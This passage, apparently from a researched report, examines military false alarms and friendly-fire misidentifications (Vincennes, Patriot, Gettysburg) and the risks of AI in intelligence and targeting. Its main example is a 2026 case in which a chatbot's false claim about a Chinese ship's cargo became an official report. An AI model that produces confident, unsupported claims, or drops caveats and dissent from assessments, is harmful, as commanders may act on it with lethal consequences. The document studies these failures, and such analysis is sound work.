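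The 1983 alarm is the exception. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and the KGB was using a computer model to help judge the danger of an American attack. A secret American report, made public in 2015 and covered by The World, concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" that year. Petrov still judged the alarm false. His decision alone does not show that tension matters little, especially since his doubts about the satellites and the number of missiles would have applied in any year.

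Politics also shaped how each government interpreted the other's mistakes. After newspapers reported the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were tremendously dangerous. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the opening of a propaganda campaign, and the United States officially replied that the letter was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was insulting. He wrote privately that false alerts were not rare and that his colleagues' complacency about them disturbed him.

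Whatever his motives, Brezhnev had reason to worry, because some precautions taken during a false alarm, such as launching command aircraft, can look to the other side like preparations for war. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and set off a chain reaction. A defence official could not assure them that this would not happen, and said he hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

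## What went wrong when crews had conflicting identifications of an aircraft?

In three incidents involving aircraft, unlike in most of the nuclear false alarms, evidence against the warning did not reach the officers who needed it. An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied jets in 2003, and another American cruiser shot down a US Navy jet in 2024. The systems used in all three incidents followed rules written by engineers rather than learning from examples.

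### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, an Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

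The ship carried Aegis, a combined radar, computer and missile system that recorded its data on tape. In the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared those tapes with what the crew said.

| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship | A descent shortly before launch. Several people remembered about 7,800 feet |
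| Speed | 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | One civilian code, 6760, throughout | A military code, 1100, and a different civilian code, 6675 |

In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, an aircraft's radio transponder answers a ship's electronic query with a code. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft answer in Mode II. American intelligence had linked the Mode II code 1100 to Iran's F-14 fighters. The sailor in charge of identification saw that code on a separate display and announced a possible F-14.

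Fogarty concluded that the code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground. When the sailor selected the airliner on his console just after take-off, the console displayed replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. That area stayed fixed as the airliner moved, and the sailor did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, which would explain how the ship received the military aircraft's reply. Aegis itself never linked the code to the airliner.

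The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer who coordinated tactical information kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, reportedly yelling by the end, although his own console should have shown it climbing. Navy medical staff suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty thought he might also have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Three others supported his report, but it is unclear whether they had reached that view independently. The air control supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell toward the sea.

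Captain Will Rogers did not check the altitude himself. The large screens in front of him could not show it in real time, and he was concentrating on the gunboats. His main air-defence adviser could have read it from the console in front of him, but passed on the shouted reports instead. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said. Another officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and told both men that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14.

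Some of Rogers's evidence against the aircraft was weak. The aircraft had not answered radio warnings, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the distress channel. Recent experience may also have misled the crew. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. These figures covered only aircraft suspicious enough to challenge, so they were a poor guide to what was likely to be leaving Bandar Abbas, where airlines had scheduled ten civilian flights that day.

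#### Did the mistakes change the outcome?

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not decide the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He added that even without the F-14 report, the crew would have treated the airliner as "unidentified assumed hostile", the label it already had. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's computers.

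Fogarty's view is the most persuasive, partly because another captain reached a different conclusion from similar data. But Crowe was right that the tapes did not prove the aircraft was an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and followed civilian routes.

#### The view from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and exchanged radar data with Vincennes. Her captain, David Carlson, recounts in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* that he accepted the F-14 label but judged that the aircraft was not a threat, because it was slow, climbing and emitting no radar signals, and he knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship. When he heard Rogers announce that he intended to shoot, Carlson reconsidered his reasoning and decided that Rogers, who had the more advanced ship, "must know something I don't know".

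Carlson's operators had meanwhile recognised the transponder code as a civilian flight's, probably one carrying pilgrims. One told Fogarty that they had reported this to the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson learned of it only after the missiles hit. Fogarty's timeline, which includes some estimated times, suggests that an operator identified the flight about three minutes before the launch. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the identification almost at the moment of launch. If the earlier time is right, Sides could have warned Vincennes.

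Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War* that Carlson had concluded the aircraft was an airliner but kept quiet because he assumed Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture. Carlson's own account is probably more accurate, since it makes him look worse. He said he should have pressed for a second look at the F-14 label and that he took some responsibility.

Vincennes's crew could easily have taken Carlson's silence for agreement. The admiral in Bahrain who approved the engagement did not provide a second opinion either. He had no usable live data link, so he relied on Vincennes's description of the target. He did tell Rogers to warn the aircraft first.

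Cox adds another possible cause. The two ships had first given the airliner different track numbers, and the shared system kept the one from Sides, 4131. When Rogers asked about the old number, 4474, the computer had already reassigned it to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so he received correct information about the wrong aircraft. Fogarty does not list this as a cause. He ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that does not rule out a question about 4474. The tapes offer some support for Cox's explanation. About two minutes before launch, a crew member called up track 4474, which was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner.

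The crew's mistaken account also reached the public first. The airliner was climbing inside its normal air corridor, but Crowe initially described it as diving and outside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

On Vincennes, the ship's system measured the aircraft more accurately than the crew reported. In Iraq, the Patriot system misclassified friendly aircraft, and Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew.

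Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar tracks by criteria such as how they fly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the system had classified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles, either tactical ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. An operator who believes the anti-radiation label thinks the missile is coming for his own battery.

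Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover weapons from many countries, and that the Tornado met them as it returned to its base in Kuwait. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, probably because the transponder had lost power. The operators had about a minute to decide and no working link to the wider air picture. They could have held their fire, and the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training had focused on recognising threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

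The Defense Science Board found similar problems across the Patriot force. The military IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Its operating procedure was also largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. (Experiments on automation bias test how readily people do this without such training.)

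The procedure suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would struggle to assess each target. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is only about one error in 20,000 sorties, but because missiles were so rare, two of the eleven targets in these figures were friendly.

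The board called for more operator control over Patriot, and SpaceNews fairly summarised its findings as saying that the system had been given too much autonomy. That summary can make the remedy sound too simple, because the crew that fired on the Tornado could already have waited but lacked the training and information that would have given them a reason to. The board recognised this and also asked for new software, displays and training.

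A third incident shows that one mistaken identification can lead to another. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which responded by bombing a radar. The board reported that the attackers had believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of the first jet ejected moments before the missile reached it, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the redacted investigation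 report the Navy released in December 2025.

The Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen, had attacked the ships with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles that night. Observers on Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets therefore appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly", and the crew took them for more cruise missiles. An aircraft landing on a carrier also descends towards the ships, which probably made the jets easier to mistake for missiles.

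Several systems could have corrected the mistake. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what was wrong with each:

- The ship's IFF equipment was not working properly, and the people on watch did not know. One account cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) says that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.
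- Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had been unreliable for weeks. It had also failed for about three hours earlier that evening.
- The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- A radar aircraft overhead was having problems with its own radar.

The IFF failure was especially dangerous because the crew did not know about it. It made a missing friendly reply almost worthless as evidence, like the early "no missile" report in the invented case. According to Air Force Times, the crew's false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working contributed to the error.

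The correct identification was available elsewhere in the strike group. At 11.25 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time, the strike group's legal officer noticed that a supposed cruise missile had "blue tracks", which marked it as friendly. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered the cruiser Gettysburg to stop, but gave no such order for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

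The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so the legal officer's warning probably came too late to save the first jet. A faster order might have prevented the second launch. It would also have protected the third aircraft, whose safety otherwise depended on the cruiser's crew deciding not to fire.

Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, although it was responsible for the group's air defence. It had no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and the carrier's air-defence briefing did not reach every unit involved. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, the cruiser's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed poor joint training, weak cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that nobody challenged the mistaken identification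 firmly enough.

The Navy judged the Gettysburg's captain much more harshly than it had judged Rogers. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used and the time he had. The Gettysburg investigators judged their captain's decision against all the information available to him, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". The second standard is more useful for preventing accidents, because investigators must ask why correct information went unused. But it can be unfair to the captain, who did not know that his equipment had failed. The investigators acknowledged that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting, and the fleet commander wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

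### Who was right, and why did it not matter?

| Case | Who or what was right | Where the contradicting information was | Why it did not change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The Aegis measurements and some operators on Sides | On consoles in Vincennes's own combat centre, and aboard Sides | Senior officers relied on spoken reports. Sides did not pass on its identification |
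| Patriot, 2003 | The aircrews, who knew that they were friendly | Outside the battery | Transponder queries and data links failed, operators had about a minute in the Tornado case, and the army had trained them to trust the software |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The aircrews and at least one member of the strike group's staff | On the strike group's displays and radio | The cruiser's crew did not know that IFF was broken, and no cease-fire order came for almost five minutes |

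The cases support different conclusions about whether to trust machines. Rogers might have spared the airliner if he had followed the recorded altitude instead of his crew, but Patriot's operators killed the Tornado's crew by following the system's classification. The altitude was a sensor reading and "anti-radiation missile" was a classification, so a rule about whether the machine or the person should prevail has to treat sensor readings and classifications differently.

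In all three cases, the mistaken identification also had an advantage over the correct one, because aircraft that did not identify themselves were open to attack and anyone who knew better had to interrupt a busy crew within minutes or seconds. Carlson would have had to contradict a more senior captain with a better radar. The strike group's legal officer had to get others to act on what he or she had noticed.

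### What carries over to systems that learn

Aegis tracked Flight 655 but did not identify the type of aircraft. Crowe stressed that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to do so. Patriot did classify its targets, but it used fixed criteria. Press accounts of the Gettysburg investigation describe faulty software, radios and procedures, and do not mention machine learning.

The human and equipment failures in these incidents could easily recur with learned systems. A better classifier would not have made the crew of Sides speak up or the battle watch captain order a cease-fire. It would also depend on the same IFF equipment and data links. If its developers trained it on exercises in which friendly aircraft almost always answered, it might treat a missing reply as strong evidence of an enemy, even when the ship's own receiver had failed. A second ship with the same software might make the same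 mistake. A Navy official told The War Zone and other reporters that the IFF problem on Gettysburg affected ships "across the board".

The error rates of Aegis and Patriot do not carry over to a learned classifier. Aegis measured altitude accurately in 1988, but this does not show that a classifier would identify aircraft accurately, nor do Patriot's mistakes show that one would mistake a Tornado for a missile. A classifier might do better by combining an aircraft's climb, speed, code and route, which Vincennes's crew did not manage to do. It could also have accepted the stray F-14 code, as the crew did, if its designers had given it the data from the display that the sailor was reading.

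Engineers who find that a written criterion is too broad can narrow it and work out which other targets the change will affect, while a learned classifier usually has no single rule to correct. Its developers can retrain it with more examples of friendly jets, but they then have to retest it on everything else because the retraining may have changed other answers.

Investigators would also need more detailed records. Aegis had saved its measurements, so Fogarty could show that the reported descent had not happened, but the system had not kept a usable record of what Rogers and his adviser called up on their consoles. For a learned system, the navy would have to save the inputs, the model version, every score the model produced and what each officer saw. Without those records, investigators might not be able to tell whether the classifier was wrong or the crew had misread it.

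## What changes when the warning is an intelligence assessment and not a missile track?

After Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Fogarty could compare the crew's reports with the altitude recorded on the ship's tapes. An assessment of intent has no such record to check it against, and the leaders it describes may change their minds after it is written.

Analysts compensate by looking for independent sources, such as an intercepted order, a photograph of ammunition leaving a depot or an agent in a ministry. This works like dual phenomenology, but only if people can tell the sources apart. The duty officer in the invented case could not tell them apart in the language model's summary, because the prose looks the same whether it draws on three sources or one.

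### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. According to an intelligence report circulating across the military, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, but this was false and the error came from a chatbot.

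An analyst at a special operations command had asked the chatbot about intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times's account of CNN's findings, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

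Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, they had gone back to the original data and found inconsistencies in how the report identified the cargo. If that is right, the check needed no new intelligence, and somebody could have made it before the aircraft took off.

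The evidence for all this is thin. CNN's sources were anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command commented. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two described the boarding party and two described the aircraft. Only one called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the cargo really was.

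It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that it was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, but nobody has confirmed this. A former senior official told CNN that internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones anyway. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that there is no public information about which checks the report had passed, or whether the analyst realised the chatbot had made a mistake.

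Many news outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their reports don't confirm it. In most versions the chatbot combined the public and secret material, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* the analyst gave it material that was already combined. The difference matters because an analyst who chose the documents could at least list them afterwards, whereas if the chatbot fetched them, only a stored record could show what it had used.

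#### Would a boarding have led to war?

Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. Perfil more cautiously notes that there is too little public evidence to tell whether the operation would have caused a clash at all.

The Yinhe incident of 1993 is some reason for caution about the larger claim. American officials accused the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US Navy ships and aircraft followed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but no fighting followed. But a forced boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, so the officials who stopped the boarding may well have prevented a serious crisis.

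The Yinhe case also shows that analysts could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, said "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". AI probably made this kind of mistake quicker to produce and easier to write up convincingly.

Recent events may have made the claim easier to believe. In late 2025, an American special operations team reportedly boarded a ship off Sri Lanka and took Chinese-made components that could improve guided missiles, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025). In April 2026, President Donald Trump said that an Iranian-flagged ship seized in the Gulf of Oman held "a gift from China". Beijing denied it, according to AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift'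 for Iran* (2026). After such cases, an officer could reasonably start with a higher base rate. But missile parts are much more common than parts for a nuclear weapon, so the specific claim still needed strong evidence.

#### What happened afterwards

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general full access to investigate. Their letter, described in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, refers to "potential AI-hallucination" and cites public reports. Warner and Reed sit on the committees that oversee intelligence and the armed forces, so they may know more than they can publish, but the letter does not independently confirm CNN's account. The senators appear to have received no public reply.

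The senators also want rules that keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence report the agencies send out. That is too much to expect, since no agency has kept out all human errors. A more realistic rule would let readers quickly find out which statements came from a machine and what evidence supports them. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the output.

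### How a guess becomes an official report

A chatbot's answer can gain authority without anyone adding evidence. CNN's account fits that pattern, but the report's text is secret, so the right-hand column below describes only what could have gone missing.

| Step | What it produced | What the next person might not have known |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst questioned the chatbot | An answer about the cargo | How the analyst phrased the question, which documents the chatbot used and whether it would have given the same answer twice |
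| The analyst used AI again | A report in the standard format | That a chatbot had identified the cargo, and how sure the analyst was |
| The military circulated the report | Copies at many headquarters | Whether anyone had compared the claim with the manifest |
| Commanders prepared to board | Orders, a boarding party and aircraft in flight | That everything rested on one identification |

Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both uranium enrichment plants and food factories need. A chatbot might answer that the pumps are "consistent with" a nuclear programme, which is true but is weak evidence of one. If a rewrite shortens this to "nuclear-related equipment", the sentence becomes a claim about the cargo's purpose. A commander who reads it in an official report will assume that an analyst has ruled out the food factory.

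The format has this effect because producing it used to take work. An analyst who had to write a report by hand also had to read the sources, and a supervisor usually read the draft. Readers learned to treat the format as a sign that this work had been done, but AI can now produce the format without the work. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarizes an unnamed commentator's similar argument that an AI-assisted assessment can gain the authority of vetted intelligence as it moves up the chain of command.

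Each office's response can then look like confirmation. A headquarters that learns aircraft are already on their way may conclude that someone else has checked the intelligence, much as Carlson assumed Rogers must know something he didn't. Officials in the ship case broke this pattern by going back to the data instead of asking whether other offices agreed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises investigations by American newspapers, reports that it killed an estimated 120 children. US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible.

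The US military had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool, according to the Los Angeles Times. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but nobody corrected the entry, and the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years late.

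AI's part in the strike is much less certain. Anthropic's Claude model was used in Maven, Palantir's targeting system, and reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the war's first day. The Decoder's article traces the failure to the missed note and the unconnected databases, and does not establish that Claude suggested the school, though its headline could leave readers thinking that AI chose it. The senators refer to an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated geographical data, but again they cite public reports.

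Accounts also conflict over whether anyone ignored a warning. The Los Angeles Times reports that the 2019 note never reached commanders. *ИИ-галлюцинации в военных целях*, a Russian article from Mosregtoday, cites CNN, via the Russian news agency TASS, for the claim that commanders disregarded a warning about badly outdated intelligence. Because that claim is indirect, it deserves less weight than a direct account. Both versions could be true if there was a general warning about old data as well as the note about the school. The article also gives a toll of nearly 200, which may not conflict with the lower toll because it includes adults as well as children.

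A better model would not have solved the central problem. If the only record it could search listed a naval facility, even a perfect summary would have been wrong. A provenance record might have helped by showing that the imagery was from about 2019, if someone had time to notice. If checking each target takes an hour, checking a thousand would keep 42 analysts working for 24 hours without a break.

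Target vetting is the military's optional process for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used this process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Shanahan saw no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

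Some targeting experts see more AI as part of the solution. Software could compare each entry with public maps and flag any mismatch for a person to examine. This use is promising because the maps would be a separate source and the software would only have to flag possible errors.

### The KGB's computer model

More than forty years ago, the Soviet Union tried to use a computer to measure the danger of an American attack. The best-known account is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence work for the White House. The "hair trigger" judgement on 1983 comes from the same report.

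According to the board, the KGB built a model in the late 1970s from about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. The model fixed the United States' score at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Soviet specialists thought their country would be safe from a surprise attack at 60 or above. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

The number measured relative strength, not American intentions. It was a warning only on the assumption that a stronger United States would be tempted to strike first. If that assumption was wrong, better data on steel production or missile numbers could not have corrected the conclusion.

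Under Operation RYAN, named after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack, KGB officers abroad looked for signs that one was being prepared, such as lights burning late in government offices and unusual drives for blood donations. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that officers sent home alarming details they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them, and that these reports made Moscow more alarmed, so it asked for more.

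A doubtful observation could therefore reach headquarters without its caveats, as the chatbot's answer apparently did in 2026. An officer in London knew that the lights might only mean cleaners were at work, but an official in Moscow saw only that several cities had reported activity at night. The official could mistake these reports for agreement between independent observers, when the officers were all following the same instruction.

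Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Simon Miles argues from Eastern bloc records that Operation RYAN was still far from a working warning system in 1983. The board took the Soviet fear more seriously, but relied partly on sources that remain secret. No public evidence shows that the model's score brought Soviet leaders close to ordering an attack, so the case is better evidence of how a warning process can distort information than of how a computer might start a war.

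### Israel's missed warning in 1973

Human analysts can make the opposite mistake. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, after Israeli intelligence had watched their armies gather for weeks. Israel's military intelligence branch, under Major General Eli Zeira, believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could counter Israel's air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the Concept".

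Analysts could fit most of the evidence into it. They treated the Egyptian build-up as an annual exercise and the Syrian one as a response to fear of an Israeli attack. On 5 October, the branch circulated a long paper that described Egypt's preparations in detail but still rated the probability of war as low. That night, Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian source of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, gave reliable warning of the attack. Israel had about ten hours left and had not mobilised its reserves.

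Zeira's confidence had some basis. In the spring of 1973, Israel took expensive precautions against an Egyptian attack that he considered unlikely, and no attack came. This made his judgement more persuasive in October, but being right about one false alarm was weak evidence that he would recognise preparations for a real attack.

Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lower-ranking intelligence officer in the southern command, disagreed. In the first days of October he wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not send them on to headquarters. According to the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, leaders were also reassured by the silence of special listening devices in Egypt, not knowing that Zeira had left them switched off. The crew of Gettysburg later made much the same mistake with their IFF equipment.

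Intelligence officers can't check a warning against a second radar, but they can ask which evidence would look different if the rival explanation were true. Tanks near the Suez Canal were about as likely in an exercise as in an invasion, so they gave little reason to favour either explanation (a likelihood ratio close to 1). It was much harder for an exercise to explain why the Soviet Union hurriedly evacuated its advisers' families from Egypt and Syria. If such an evacuation were 20 times as likely before a war as at other times (an invented figure), it would raise the estimated chance of war from 5 per cent to 51 per cent.

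A machine probably would not have done better. Egypt had repeatedly moved troops to the canal and withdrawn them, so software trained on those events might have learned that large deployments were harmless. A program could have listed the evidence that didn't fit the exercise explanation, but somebody would still have had to take the list seriously.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Intelligence agencies already have practices meant to prevent these failures. The American rule on sources, Intelligence Community Directive 206, requires analysts to cite the reports behind a finished assessment and describe the quality of their sources. A reader can then trace a claim through the cited report to whoever first collected the information, and can see when several reports come from the same person and so count as one source.

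Human analysts have often failed to notice when many reports come from a single source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies concluded that the country had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. They relied almost entirely on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whose false claims the Defense Intelligence Agency had distributed in about a hundred reports.

AI drafting can make it harder to trace a claim to its source. A language model can add a reference to every sentence, but the reference is also generated text and may point to a document that does not support the claim. Software can keep a more reliable record by saving the question, the model version and every document the model received. This record shows which documents the model could have used, but not which one a particular sentence depends on. It may also be lost if the analyst copies the answer into another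 program to format it.

Another danger is that AI-written reports become sources for later ones. If the false report on the ship had stayed in a government database, an analyst at another agency might have asked a chatbot about Chinese nuclear shipments and received the same claim with an official reference. To prevent this, an agency has to withdraw a false report and find everything that drew on it, which is feasible only if it recorded each document's sources at the time of writing.

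The practice can continue if each important claim links to the original wording, its date and its collector. AI could help by finding reports that repeat one another. An analyst should still open the sources behind any claim that might lead to armed action, because the officials in the ship case found the error only when they did so.

### Keeping the stated confidence

In 1951, an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officers responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had all approved the wording, but when he asked what they had understood by it, their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

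American intelligence agencies now attach numbers to words that express probability. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. The directive also bars analysts from putting a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers.

A model asked to make a draft shorter or clearer can undo this work, for example by changing "likely" to "very likely" because the sentence reads better, or by removing "if the manifest is accurate". A program can easily compare the two drafts and highlight every changed estimate or missing condition, but the comparison can't show whether the original estimate was sensible.

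Judging how far to trust a probability in an intelligence assessment requires a record of past estimates. Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty. This is impressive if the prediction was specific and the company made few others that failed. But one success is almost no evidence of calibration, since a program that gave every feared invasion an 80 per cent chance would also have got this one right. A government customer should ask for all the company's forecasts of this kind and the date it made each one.

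### Keeping the dissent

An agency that disagrees with a joint American intelligence estimate can have its objection printed in the document. The State Department's intelligence bureau did this in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. It did not accept that the evidence showed a restarted nuclear weapons programme, and it doubted that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Later inspections supported the bureau. But the government's public version of the estimate, released the same month, left out the agencies' named dissents.

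The advisory board found a similar weakness in American assessments of the Soviet war scare. In their 1984 estimates, analysts had confidently dismissed the idea that Soviet leaders feared an imminent attack. The board wanted estimates on matters of national survival to include alternative explanations when important evidence conflicted, and to compare the risks of being wrong about each. Such a comparison would have been useful even if the original judgement was correct, because a president could have taken modest precautions against the other possibility.

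An AI model that drafts one assessment from several agencies' papers may obscure their disagreements, and a single percentage removes them completely. The commentator summarised by HeadTopics imagines an AI system reporting a 63.7 per cent chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, which would hide what the advisers disagreed about.

Dissent may also disappear before anyone combines the agencies' papers. If several agencies use the same underlying model and overlapping data, their first drafts may agree. Analysts could avoid this by writing down their own judgements before they consult the model, at least on questions of war.

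Agencies can also ask a model to argue against a draft. Israel created a unit of human devil's advocates in military intelligence after 1973, and a model could do some of this work in seconds. It might point out that a piece of cargo has an innocent use, which a hurried analyst had missed. But it would work from the documents it was given, whereas Siman-Tov had followed the Egyptian army closely and was willing to put his name to an unpopular view. A commander can also telephone a named officer to discuss an objection. Agencies should therefore keep officers' objections in their own words, next to the main judgement, and prevent drafting software from shortening them.

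## Do people trust machine advice too much or too little?

An officer who objects to a machine-written assessment may have noticed a real error, or may simply dislike taking advice from a machine. Psychologists call the latter algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even where it is more accurate than a person. The opposite tendency, automation bias, leads people to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, or to stop looking because the machine has given no warning. The same person can make both mistakes, so a commander can't fix the problem just by telling staff to trust the machine more or less.

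### Cadets and civilians

The most direct military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn on 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide, from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, but randomized whether its advice was correct regardless of the description.

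In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets.

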